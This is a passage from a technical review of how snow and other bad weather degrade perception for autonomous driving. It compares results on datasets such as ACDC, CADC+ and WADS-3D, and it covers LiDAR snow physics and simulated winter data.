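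Mahin and colleagues used the detectors' scores on clear American images as the baseline for snowy Swiss ones, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of snow from the effect of the change in country. Separating them would have required scores on clear Swiss images, which ACDC also provides.

ACDC contains 4,006 pairs of images, each matching a scene in fog, rain, snow or darkness with the same place in normal conditions. The images come from repeated drives along the same routes, and an algorithm paired them by GPS position. It kept the pairs in order, so a later image from a snowy drive could never match an earlier point on the clear drive. The dataset now also includes labels for 1,503 of the normal images.

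With labels on both halves, the total loss splits into two parts:

American clear − Swiss snow = (American clear − Swiss clear) + (Swiss clear − Swiss snow)

Suppose a detector scores 68 on clear American images, 60 on clear Swiss images and 52 on snowy Swiss images. It loses 8 points with the change of country and camera, and another 8 with the change to snow. Traffic also differs between the two Swiss drives, so the second drop is not purely an effect of snow, but it is a much better estimate of that effect than the full 16 points.

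*Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) shows a model trained on Cityscapes labeling clear images more accurately than bad-weather images of the same scenes. The comparison consists of example pictures, so it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

### Segmentation from Cityscapes to ACDC

Segmentation researchers usually train on Cityscapes and test on ACDC. Both datasets come from central Europe, so geography matters less than in the American test, although the cameras differ. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). It applies the overlap measure for boxes to the pixels of each class, then averages over 19 classes.

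In 2021, ACDC's makers trained DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time and tested it on all of them.

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Compared with training on Cityscapes, training on snowy images raised the score on snow by 28.5 points. Training on rainy images raised it by 21.5 points, even though they included no snow. The rain training set was also much smaller, with about 400 images compared with 2,975 in Cityscapes.

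Training on one kind of bad weather seems to help a model in another, but the shared camera and region probably explain part of the gain. The model trained at night beat the Cityscapes model by 7.6 points in daytime snow, even though darkness has little in common with snow. An engineer with no snowy recordings might still benefit from adding rainy ones from the car's own cameras.

Training on snow data did not remove all errors. Even when models were tested on the same condition they were trained on, scores for road and pavement were lowest in snow, because snow cover makes the two look alike.

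Those results are now out of date. In October 2026, *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) introduced SIFR, a method that scored 75.3 in snow after training only on Cityscapes labels. The table compares it with two earlier methods that also trained only on Cityscapes, and with HRNet, a 2021 network that trained on ACDC's labels for all four conditions.

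| Method | Training labels | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | Cityscapes | 64.3 | 24.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| HGFormer (2023) | Cityscapes | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| SIFR (2026) | Cityscapes | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| HRNet (2021) | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

A model trained without labeled snow images now does about as well in snow as a 2021 model trained with them. It does much better in fog but is still 7 points behind at night. The scores may come from different subsets of ACDC, so small differences mean little.

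Not all networks trained on ACDC's labels have improved much since 2021. *LiDSeg*, published in November 2026, reached 75.1 across all four conditions, level with HRNet's 75.0. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, reached 75.7 using ACDC images without the labels.

Other recent models still score much lower when moved from Cityscapes to ACDC. The model in *FRIEREN* (2025) scored 81.9 on Cityscapes and 61.9 on ACDC without adaptation.

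### How much large pretrained models help

SIFR builds on two large pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP was trained on web images and their captions, and DINOv2 on unlabeled images. SIFR leaves both unchanged and trains only the layers that combine their outputs and turn them into a pixel map. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for unseen conditions, describes the move to such models as a paradigm change that has brought significant gains.

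Because the web has many images of snowy streets, SIFR's source-only score understates how badly a system that had never encountered snow would fail. This is good news for an engineer who wants a car that works in winter, but the result is less informative about conditions that are also rare on the web.

Web-scale pretraining explains at most part of the improvement. The snow score rose by 25.5 points from RobustNet to SIFR, but HGFormer, a transformer that used neither CLIP nor DINOv2, had already achieved 18.8 points of that gain by 2023. The remaining gap may also be larger than SIFR's near-tie with HRNet suggests, because a large pretrained model that was also trained on labeled snow images would probably beat HRNet.

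The gains may arise because these models' features change little when a scene's appearance changes. *The Constant Eye* (2026) compares the features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with those of an ordinary driving network on the same scenes in different visual styles. DINOv3's features stayed consistent and preserved the layout of the scene. In one of the altered scenes, a driving planner built on the ordinary network output a speed close to zero.

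Stable features don't prevent every error. Li and colleagues point out that DINOv3's pretraining data include far fewer images of bad weather than of good. When they put DINOv3 into an established method for adapting to unlabelled images, the resulting model confused sky with road in snow and fog. Their own version reduced the problem but scored 77.4 on sky, compared with 95.6 for an earlier method built on a smaller network. Their version had the higher overall score because it did better on most other classes.

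For object detection, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, compared three models that had received no training on the team's own driving images. YOLOv8 and Co-DETR, a large transformer, had both learned from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. SAM3 is a much more broadly pretrained model that finds whatever objects a user names in text. The team drove four kinds of route in six difficult conditions and labelled 30 images for each combination. Averaged over the four routes, the scores were:

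| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |

In snow, SAM3 had no advantage over Co-DETR. In darkness it was far ahead of both.

Gohari and colleagues recorded in good light on only one route, a university campus. There, YOLOv8 scored 26% lower in snow than in good light, close to the YOLO losses in the BDD100K test, and Co-DETR scored 14% lower. SAM3 scored 12% higher in snow, probably more because of the choice of 30 images than because snow helped. The comparison at least keeps the route and cameras the same.

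SAM3 averaged 56.1 over all the difficult conditions, which Gohari and colleagues consider too low for safety-critical driving. It is also too slow to run on a car in real time.

### The Nordland railway

Place recognition is the task of matching a new image to an earlier image of the same location, and robots use it to work out where they are. Footage of the Nordland line in Norway, filmed from the front of a train in each of the four seasons, allows an unusually well-controlled test of how season affects this task. The route is 729 km long, according to *Joint Multi-Condition Representation Modelling via Matrix Factorisation for Visual Place Recognition* (2025). The train follows the same rails every time, so the viewpoint hardly changes and most of the difference between two images of a place comes from season and light.

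In the usual test, a program receives an image from one season and searches the 27,592 images from another. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the program's top match is correct.

Papers differ widely in what they count as a correct match. *QdaVPR* (2026) accepts a match within 10 frames of the true position, or about 260 metres at the average spacing of about 26 metres per frame. A harder version of the test, which *Region Matters* (2026) also uses, searches the entire winter run for matches to 2,760 summer images. *AdaptVPR* (2026) scores this version with a tolerance of one frame.

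Older methods did badly on Nordland. *VL2Spike* (2026) reports that NetVLAD, long a standard neural network for place recognition, was right 35% of the time when it had to answer every query. SAD, which adds up the differences in brightness between two images, was right 45% of the time. NetVLAD's learned features were apparently less stable across seasons than the raw layout of light and dark. On Oxford RobotCar, which was filmed from a car rather than a train on fixed rails, NetVLAD was slightly ahead of SAD.

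Later networks scored much higher. Ali-bey, Chaib-draa and Giguère reported a recall@1 of 58.4% using a conventional convolutional network in *MixVPR* (2023). Izquierdo and Civera reached 76.0% using a method built on DINOv2 in *Optimal Transport Aggregation for Visual Place Recognition* (2024). As in segmentation, a large pretrained model coincided with a large gain, although the two methods also combine features differently.

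Matching sequences of images instead of single ones makes the task much easier. In *Flexible and Efficient Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Sequential Visual Place Recognition* (2025), three such methods had almost perfect recall on Nordland. The paper calls Nordland an easy dataset because the light differs little between the runs it compares. *Region Matters* presents the summer-to-winter version as an extreme seasonal test. These descriptions can both be right, because a series of bends, bridges and stations in the right order is hard to mistake even when individual snowy clearings look alike.

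This solution can't be applied unchanged to pedestrian detection, because pedestrians don't appear in the same places and order on every trip, as landmarks along a railway do.

Nordland also tests only cameras. Researchers have paid less attention to cross-season place recognition with LiDAR and radar, according to *One year in a forest* (2026), which tests all three kinds of sensor over a full year in a subarctic forest.

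### Wildlife cameras

Biologists strap automatic cameras to trees and leave them for months, so each camera records one background through changing light, foliage and sometimes snow. A model that sorts the pictures by species can learn to rely on that background and then fail when the biologists install a camera somewhere else.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured distribution shift in *WILDS*, a collection of tests. Their version of iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from many countries, has 182 classes. They trained a model on about 130,000 photographs from 243 cameras. One test set came from the same cameras on other days, and another from 48 cameras not used in training.

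| Measure | Same cameras, other days | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs correct | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into a score for each species, then averages the scores with equal weight. It fell by a third, while the share of photographs classified correctly fell by only 4 percentage points. Performance dropped mainly on the rare species, much as it dropped mainly on buses rather than cars in the snow test. The mix of species also changes from camera to camera, so the model has to handle label shift as well as new backgrounds.

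The data are split by camera rather than by season. A new camera brings a different angle, habitat and set of animals all at once, so these figures can't show how much of the loss a change of season would cause at a site used in training.

### Predicting new conditions from familiar ones

Models' results in familiar conditions often predict their results in new ones, which is useful because testing every candidate model in every season takes a lot of work. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared a wide range of models on familiar and shifted data, including the iWildCam split between old and new cameras. On most of the shifts, accuracy on the new data rose with accuracy on the familiar data, close to a straight line. This relationship held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

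The BDD100K detectors fit this pattern. Ranked by clear-weather score, they keep the same order in snow, except that Faster R-CNN overtakes YOLOv8n.

A line fitted to models' clear-weather and snow scores helps an engineer choose between models, but every model on it may do badly in snow. To find the line, someone must first test several models on labelled snowy images. A new model's clear-weather score then gives a rough estimate of its snow score, provided the new model resembles those used to find the line.

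The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

ACDC gives an example from driving in which the network that scored higher in good weather scored lower in bad weather. When trained only on Cityscapes, HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC, while DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 65.1 and 38.0. HRNet was capable of learning bad weather, since it scored highest of the four networks trained on ACDC's own labels. ACDC suggests that HRNet may have overfitted to Cityscapes. When trained on both datasets together, HRNet scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so learning bad weather did not lower its score in good weather.

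A model that does well on one new dataset may do poorly on another. The SIFR paper lists scores for two older methods trained on Cityscapes. WildNet scored slightly higher than IBN-Net on BDD100K, 50.9 to 48.6, but much lower on ACDC's snow images, 28.4 to 49.6.

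## Paired and controlled comparisons that isolate snow

The test that moved detectors from American to Swiss streets changed the country and camera along with the snow, so it could not isolate the effect of snow. Researchers in Ontario and Michigan have tried to do so using LiDAR data. The Ontario team matched snowy drives with clear ones by the same car and found that snow makes other cars harder to detect. The Michigan team sorted snowy recordings by how hard it was snowing and found that detection improved as the snow got heavier.

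### How snow affects LiDAR

According to Farhani, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *3D Roadway Scene Object Detection with LiDARs in Snowfall Conditions*, the power of a laser pulse's echo from an object at distance R is proportional to

β × e^(−2αR) / R²

where β is the object's reflectivity and α measures how quickly the air and anything in it remove light from the beam. The exponent contains a 2 because the light travels out and back.

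In clear air, the attenuation coefficient α is about 0.0000015 per metre, so an echo from 100 metres loses 0.03% of its power to the air. If snowfall raises α to 0.005 per metre, a car 20 metres away returns 82% of the power it would in clear air, and one 100 metres away returns 37%. The distant car's echo is weak even in clear air, so in snow it may be too faint for the sensor to register.

Snowflakes also reflect the laser, which adds false points to the scan. *DSOR* (2021), which introduces a filter for removing these points, describes flakes as solid objects, often narrower than the laser beam, that scatter its light diffusely. On a day of heavy snow in February 2022, Farhani and colleagues found most of the false points within 10 metres of the sensor. They then added simulated snow to a clear scan and ran a pretrained network on it. The network had difficulty distinguishing cars from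 flakes within that range, but it could still detect objects despite the weaker signal. This is weak evidence, since the network was trained on data from a different LiDAR and mislabelled parts of cars even in the clear scan.

Snow can also hide objects completely. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), powder thrown up by a car ahead can leave a gap in the scan, and so can snow or meltwater on the sensor window.

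*Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026) describes an indoor test with a LiDAR behind a plexiglass window, six metres from a snow gun. Doubling the gun's water flow made the target's visible area shrink about 38% faster. Dry snow blocked the view sooner than wet snow, even though more wet snow stuck to the window. Snow built up on the window until it blocked the sensor, so the test measured the combined effect of flakes in the air and snow on the window.

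Settled snow on a car can make the car easier for LiDAR to detect. Smooth paint reflects a laser pulse that hits at an angle away from the sensor, while snow scatters the light in many directions, including back to the sensor. A layer of snow also makes the car bigger. *Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026) reports a controlled test with four LiDAR models, in which snow-covered cars returned more points and stronger echoes than clean ones.

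### How CADC+ pairs snowy and clear drives

CADC, the winter dataset from the Waterloo region, originally had no clear-weather data. Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) added some in *How Hard is Snow?* and called the combined dataset CADC+. Two older datasets covered both kinds of weather but had few labelled frames. Ithaca365 had about 4,700 clear and 1,800 snowy labelled frames. DENSE had about 6,200 and 4,700, but its snowfall was lighter than CADC's.

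The Waterloo car had already recorded more than 400 clear sequences on four days in 2018, some of them only a day away from a snowy drive. To find a partner for each of 74 snowy sequences, Tang and colleagues went through four steps:

1. They converted each route into evenly spaced points, because the car had recorded at fixed time intervals and the frames bunched up wherever it drove slowly.
2. They calculated what share of each snowy route lay close to each clear route, using several distances to allow for different lanes.
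3. They preferred a clear drive that covered the whole snowy route in the same lane, then one that covered at least 95% of it on the same road. If several were equally good, a person chose among them by coverage and by the number and variety of other road users.
4. They cut each clear drive to match its partner and sampled it at 2 to 10 frames per second to get at least 100 frames.

For 21 of the 74 snowy sequences (28%), no clear drive was a close match, so the team paired them with clear drives from different places. They matched 15 by type of place, such as one car park with another, and the other six by the kind of road users present, such as a busy campus junction with a busy city one. All the clear drives date from 2018, while some of the snowy ones date from February 2019.

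Even so, the two halves are similar. With labels equally sparse in both, the clear half has about 89,800 labelled cars and the snowy half 82,200. The number of LiDAR points per object is almost the same in both, but cars moved faster in clear weather.

The snowy and clear drives in CADC+ both come from the cold months, so comparing them leaves out most other seasonal changes, such as summer foliage. The clear drives may also include settled snow, which would narrow the comparison further.

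### Spreading the labels thinly

Tang and colleagues could afford to label only about 30% of the new frames. They labelled every frame in the validation sequences so that the test scores would be accurate, but only every tenth frame in the training sequences. Labelling a tenth of the training sequences in full would have cost about the same but covered far fewer streets and cars.

They then trained a base model on only the frames that people had labelled. They also trained a semi-supervised model on those frames and the ones in between, which the base model had labelled.

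The first test of this method used the original snowy data, where people had labelled every frame. A base model trained on all those labels had an AP of 70.15 for cars, and one trained on every tenth label scored 67.39. The semi-supervised model, trained with machine-generated labels in place of the other nine-tenths, scored 70.78, so the replacement did not reduce accuracy.

For the weather comparison, the team thinned the snowy training labels to match the clear ones. They used one detector, VoxelNeXt, which combined five successive LiDAR scans, and tested it only on detecting cars. The five training mixes took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their labels from snow, and each had about the same total number of labels. The table shows AP for the 0% and 100% snow cases.

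| Training data | Model | Tested on snow | Tested on clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Base | 64.16 | 73.51 |
| Snow | Base | 67.39 | 69.16 |
| Clear | Semi-supervised | 67.88 | 74.46 |
| Snow | Semi-supervised | 70.78 | 73.06 |

### Splitting the gap

The base model trained on clear data scored 9.35 points lower on snow than on clear weather. Training on snow instead recovered part of that gap:

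- Total gap: 73.51 − 64.16 = 9.35
- Recovered by snowy training data: 67.39 − 64.16 = 3.23
- Remaining: 73.51 − 67.39 = 6.12

Snowy training data closed about a third of the gap. Tang and colleagues conclude that snow adds both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Training on snow improves detection in snow, so some of the error came from unfamiliarity. But a model trained and tested on snow still does worse than one trained and tested on clear weather, which suggests that snow also destroys information.

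The 3.23 and 6.12 points do not separate reducible from irreducible error, because the semi-supervised results show that some of the 6.12 was reducible. When the snow-trained model also learned from the unlabelled snowy frames, its score on snow rose by 3.39 points, and the remaining gap shrank to 3.68. The sensor and the weather had not changed, so the base model had lacked enough training data.

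Adding unlabelled clear frames to the clear-trained model raised its score on snow by 3.72 points, more than the 3.23 gained by replacing all the clear labels with snowy ones. The 3.23 therefore isn't a clean measure of the benefit of snowy data either. When a team adds snowy recordings and its model improves, part of the improvement may come from having more recordings.

The split also depends on the scoring method. Under a stricter score that includes cars that are harder to detect, the base model's gap was 8.57 points, and snowy training data recovered only 1.92 of them, or 22%.

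Differences between the snowy and clear validation sets also affect the remaining 6.12 points. The sets contain different cars, some in different places, and one set may be harder for reasons unrelated to snow. AP points also do not add up the way error rates do, because AP combines missed objects with false detections. The calculation uses only one detector, one class of object and one type of LiDAR, and the scores have no error margins.

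CADC+ is too small to estimate the irreducible part properly. Researchers would have to add snowy training data until the score levelled off, then compare that score with a clear-weather score that had also levelled off.

### How much snow to put in the training set

Scores on snow rose until snowy data made up about 75% of the training set. Training entirely on snow was slightly worse. Tang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the snow barely affects some cars in the snowy validation set, so clear-weather examples still help the model find them.

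Training only on clear-weather data generally gave the highest clear-weather scores, especially for the base models. With semi-supervised training, however, an even mix came close to the best score in both kinds of weather. Tang and colleagues recommend that mix for a detector that will encounter both.

These results apply to a team with a fixed labelling budget. The total number of labels was fixed, so every snowy label replaced a clear one. Most teams already have a large clear-weather dataset and want to know what happens when they add snowy data without removing anything. In that case, the slight disadvantage of too much snow might not appear.

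### Why de-snowed data can't replace clear data

Removing the flakes from a snowy scan seems an easy way to get a matching clear one, because the street, cars and labels stay the same and there is no need to find a similar drive. Tang and colleagues tried this with two programs, DROR and LiSnowNet. DROR removes points that have too few neighbours, allowing for the way points spread out with distance. LiSnowNet is a neural network that learns to remove snow.

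A model trained on de-snowed scans should score about the same as one trained on real clear scans if the two kinds of scan were equivalent. The table shows the results for the base models.

| Training data | Tested on snow | Tested on clear |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64.16 | 73.51 |
| De-snowed by DROR | 62.98 | 66.80 |
| De-snowed by LiSnowNet | 64.88 | 68.82 |
| Snow | 67.39 | 69.16 |

When tested on snow, the model trained on LiSnowNet-filtered data scored within a point of the clear-trained model. On clear weather, it scored 4.69 points lower than the clear-trained model and slightly lower than the model trained on unfiltered snow. Tang and colleagues conclude that the match on snow was misleading, because de-snowing had made the training data worse in general and the two scores were close only by coincidence.

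De-snowing filters of this kind delete some real points and leave some flakes behind. They can't restore parts of a car hidden by flakes or strengthen echoes weakened by snow, and they don't remove settled snow. A de-snowed scan has fewer points but is still affected by snow, so an engineer who uses one as the clear-weather baseline will misjudge the effect of snow.

### The WADS-3D results

Researchers at Michigan Tech recorded the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS) around Houghton, on Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where more than five metres of snow fall in an average year. They concentrated on heavy snowfall and occasional white-outs. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) drew boxes around the cars in 2,050 of the dataset's LiDAR scans to create WADS-3D. They used each scan twice, with a different facing direction each time, which gave 4,100 frames and 30,104 labelled cars.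 They left out pedestrians and cyclists because they were too rare.

Yang and Bos measured snowfall by counting the snow points in each scan. One filter picked out isolated points, and a second kept those with weak echoes. They counted between 764 and 19,386 snow points per scan in WADS-3D, and between 142 and 4,447 in CADC. They analysed the two datasets separately, sorting the frames of each into bins from lightest to heaviest snowfall, with a similar number of cars in each bin.

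Yang and Bos tested five detectors on WADS-3D and CADC. The WADS-3D test was source-only, meaning the detectors had trained only on clear-weather German data from KITTI. CADC's LiDAR has 32 laser channels, compared with 64 for KITTI and WADS-3D, so Yang and Bos first retrained the detectors on half of CADC with the snowflakes filtered out, then tested them on the other half with the snowflakes left in.

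On WADS-3D, AP rose with snowfall for all five detectors. It also rose on CADC, but less steadily. Most of the improvement came from finding more of the labelled cars. False detections went up and down, but not enough to cancel the gain.

To test whether the snowflakes were responsible, Yang and Bos removed them from the test scans and ran the detectors again. On WADS-3D, AP improved by an average of 6.72%, but it still rose from the light-snow bins to the heavy-snow bins. Falling snow therefore lowered AP, as the physics predicts, but something else that accompanied heavy snowfall more than offset this.

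On CADC, removing the flakes made almost no difference. Yang and Bos suggest that detectors can ignore a moderate number of flakes but not the much denser clutter in WADS-3D. Training may also explain the different results, because the CADC detectors had already trained on data from the same region and sensor, while the WADS-3D detectors had trained only on data from Germany. Separating these explanations would require retraining the detectors on WADS-3D and repeating the filtering.

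### More points per car

To find out what had made the cars easier to detect, Yang and Bos trained another model to predict whether a detector would find a given car. Its inputs included the car's distance, size, number of LiDAR points and echo strength, along with snowfall and other features of the scene. They then calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions.

On WADS-3D, the number of points on the car and the car's distance together accounted for about 40% to 50% of the total contribution, while snowfall accounted for less than 3%. On CADC, the number of points accounted for about 55%, and the strength of the echo for 18%.

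Cars in the heavier-snow bins also had more points. The correlation between snowfall and average points per car was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. On WADS-3D, average distance had no significant trend with snowfall, so the extra points don't seem to come from cars being closer. But the reported significance levels imply 15 bins for CADC and only 10 for WADS-3D, which is too few to rule out a moderate trend in distance.

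Snowfall could still matter despite its tiny contribution, because it can change the number of points on a car, which the analysis counts separately. If flakes block half of a car's points and the detector misses the car, the analysis would attribute the miss to the low number of points, although snow was the cause. Likewise, if settled snow adds points to a car and helps the detector find it, the analysis would attribute the detection to the higher number of points.

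Yang and Bos offer three hypotheses about how snow could help:

- Snow covers bushes and rough road edges, which makes the background smoother and the cars more distinct.
- Flakes close to a car are hard to distinguish from the car itself, so they add points to its outline.
- Snow on the bodywork scatters light back to the sensor that bare paint would reflect away.

The controlled test with four LiDARs supports the idea that snow on the bodywork adds points and strengthens echoes. It doesn't prove that this happened in WADS-3D or CADC, because Yang and Bos did not measure how much snow lay on each car in those recordings. Heavy snowfall and thick snow on cars don't always coincide, since a car parked overnight may carry 20 centimetres of snow under a clear sky and a moving car may carry little even in a storm.

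Other explanations involve no physical benefit from snow. Traffic may be lighter in a storm, so fewer cars are partly hidden behind others. Frames with heavy snow may also come from different streets, with different vehicles parked along them.

Labelling could have a similar effect. Suppose a detector finds seven of the ten cars on a street and misses three that have only a few points each. In heavy snow, annotators may also miss two of those three, leaving eight labelled cars. The detector's recall then rises from 70% to 88%, although it still finds the same seven cars. The average number of points per labelled car also rises. Yang and Bos's results can't rule this out, because the evaluation treats the annotators' labels as the complete list of cars.

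The snowy and clear halves of CADC+ have almost the same number of points per object, although the snowy half should have more if settled snow added many points to cars. The points gained from settled snow may roughly equal those lost to falling snow, or cars in the clear winter drives may have been snow-covered too. The rise in points across CADC's snowfall bins may also come mainly from differences between streets.

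### Pooled datasets

Studies that combine recordings from different sources have found much larger effects of snow. Yang and Bos cite a 2024 analysis by Sun and colleagues that reported a drop of up to 50% in vehicle detection in heavy snow. The analysis combined four datasets, including CADC and WADS, recorded by different research groups with different LiDARs. Yang and Bos warn that such pooling can confuse the effect of the weather with that of the sensor.

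Suppose, for example, that one LiDAR lets a detector find 80% of cars and another 50%, whatever the weather. If 90% of the light-snow data comes from the better sensor and 90% of the heavy-snow data from the worse one, the detector finds 77% of cars in light snow and 53% in heavy snow. Detection seems to drop by almost a third, although snow had no effect.

This means the 50% figure can't be used to estimate the drop for a given car when snow begins to fall. The reported drop may still be correct, since the indoor test showed that severe snow can blind a LiDAR completely.

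### Reconciling the results

The Ontario and Michigan findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams compared different things.

| | CADC+ | WADS-3D study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Clear weather with snow | Lighter snow with heavier snow |
| Places | Same road for most pairs | Not matched |
| Points per car | Almost equal | Rose with snowfall |
| Separates falling from settled snow | No | Partly, by filtering out flakes |

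WADS-3D has no clear-weather recordings from Michigan, so the rise in AP can't show whether detectors did better in a storm than they would have on the same street on a clear day. Detection could fall when snow begins and then recover somewhat as snow covers the cars. It could also fall steadily as snow gets heavier on any given street, while the heaviest snow happened to occur in recordings where the cars were easier to detect. Either pattern would fit both sets of results.

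The evidence that falling snow harms detection is stronger, because Yang and Bos tested detection on the same cars, from the same position, with the flakes present and with them filtered out. The filter isn't perfect, but its errors could explain the 6.72% gain only if they consistently helped detection. Filtering still can't measure all of the harm, because it doesn't restore the points that the flakes blocked.

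Snow on the sensor is largely a separate problem. During the WADS recordings, ice often built up so quickly that the crew could record only short segments before cleaning the sensors by hand. Scores from such recordings could be much higher than those of a robotaxi with no crew or effective system to clean its sensors.

A fair comparison of clear and snowy weather would use the same LiDAR, streets and parked cars, with the cars recorded from the same distances and angles. Every detector would train on the same amount of data. Annotators would label the cars in the clear recording and reuse those labels for the snowy one, so that an undetected car would count as missed even if snow hid it.

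Falling and settled snow also need to be tested separately. Researchers could record a parked car in four states: clean in clear air, clean in falling snow, snow-covered in clear air, and snow-covered in falling snow. If a detector found the car 90%, 80%, 94% and 86% of the time, respectively, then falling snow would lower the detection rate by 10 points for the clean car and 8 for the covered one, while snow cover would raise it by 4 points in clear air and 6 in falling snow. Simulations can't yet replace this test because they typically model snow in the air but not on the cars.

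This comparison should not match cars on their number of points, because snow changes that number and matching on it would remove much of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure. Matching on distance makes sense, because weather doesn't change how far a parked car is from the sensor.

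## Simulated and generated winter data

A simulator can render the same street twice, once in clear weather and once in a snowstorm, with every parked car in the same place. Real recordings such as CADC+ and WADS-3D only approximate this comparison. The program that places the cars also records their positions, so nobody has to label the images. But a simulated or generated storm contains only the effects that somebody programmed or that a model learned from its training images.

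Researchers make artificial winter data in four main ways:

| Method | Starting point | What the researcher controls | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A clear photograph | Number of flakes, colour, brightness | Depth, changed light and shadows, realistic snow cover |
| LiDAR simulation | A clear LiDAR scan | Snowfall rate, flake size | Snow on cars, roads and the sensor |
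| Virtual world | A 3D model of a place | Weather, season, time of day, traffic | Fine visual detail, sensor faults, sometimes snow itself |
| Image generation | A photograph, label map or text | Style, and sometimes which part of the image changes | Any guarantee that the picture still matches its labels |

### Filters over photographs

Simulated snow became a routine robustness test with ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of image corruption, including snow, frost and fog, to ordinary photographs at five strengths. Their snow filter whitens the picture and adds random specks blurred into streaks. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* later applied the same filters to Cityscapes. With these filters, researchers can test every model on the same simulated snow and reuse the original labels.

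Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) describe a more elaborate method in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*. They overexpose bright regions to imitate settled snow, add flakes, remove 70% of the colour, shift the rest towards blue and darken the result. The overexposure imitates snow cover only crudely, since a pale wall may turn white while dark asphalt stays dark.

Flat overlays also don't match the scene behind them. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, show examples from a dataset of artificially rainy photographs, in which the streaks look the same at every distance and the scene keeps its direct sunlight and hard shadows. In video, the artificial flakes in *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) don't respond to the camera's motion, whereas real flakes appear to rush towards a moving car.

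### Simulating flakes in LiDAR scans

LiDAR simulation has firmer physics behind it. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, start from a real clear-weather scan and change it in four steps:

1. They scatter flakes at random around the sensor, as solid spheres whose number and size depend on the snowfall rate.
2. For each laser beam, they work out which flakes it hits and what share of the beam each one blocks.
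3. They calculate the echo from every flake and from the object behind them.
4. They keep the strongest echo as the measured point.

An echo's strength is proportional to

reflectivity × share of the beam / distance²

The simulated beam is 3 cm wide at 10 metres, so a 3 mm flake there blocks about a tenth of it. With a reflectivity of 0.9, the flake's echo is 0.9 × 0.1 / 10², or 0.0009. Suppose a car 40 metres away has a reflectivity of 0.5 and receives the other nine-tenths of the beam. Its echo is 0.5 × 0.9 / 40², or 0.00028. The flake's echo is about three times as strong, so the car's point disappears and a false point appears at 10 metres.

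Hahner and colleagues also simulate wet ground, because a film of water reflects the lidar pulse away from the sensor, so parts of the road are missing from the scan.

Seven detectors trained on clear scans, with simulated snow and wet ground added to one scan in ten, were tested on 1,404 scans recorded in real heavy snowfall. The simulation raised AP for cars for all seven, by 0.5 to 2.1 points and by 1.2 on average. The best detector improved from 39.7 to 41.8. Without the simulation, the same detector scored 45.4 in clear weather. In light snowfall, the average gain was only 0.2 points.

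Whether training on simulated snow helps depends on how the snow is simulated. An earlier program, LISA, weakens every point according to its distance, including points whose beams hit no flakes. Training with LISA lowered AP in heavy snow by an average of 0.5 points. Removing flakes with DROR lowered it by 0.9 points, consistent with the poor results of de-snowing on CADC+.

These gains were measured on real snow, but they are small. The main comparison includes no detector trained on real snowy scans, so it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement the simulation achieved.

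Later simulators offer finer control. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) starts from the diameter each flake would have if it melted and multiplies it by a factor of 1 to 5. Low values represent wet, compact snow, and high values represent dry clumps.

### The missing snow cover

Hahner and colleagues simulate falling snow and wet roads, but not snow on the cars. Yang and Bos criticise this omission, which they consider typical of snow simulations. Such simulations usually show detection getting steadily worse as snowfall increases, so an engineer relying on one would not have expected the opposite trend in WADS-3D.

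Snow cover is a problem for cameras mostly because it hides features such as lane markings. *SnowyLane* (2025) reviews lane-detection methods designed for bad weather and finds that the earlier ones did not consider snow-covered roads. Simulated snowfall that leaves lane markings visible gives a detector no training examples of covered markings.

*Weather-Magician* (2025) is an exception. In a reconstructed 3D scene, it builds up snow only on surfaces tilted less than 30 degrees from horizontal, and it keeps the snow consistent as the viewpoint moves. This angle limit suits roofs, bonnets and roads, but it leaves out the wind-driven snow that sticks to vertical surfaces such as signs and the backs of lorries.

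### SHIFT and gradual change

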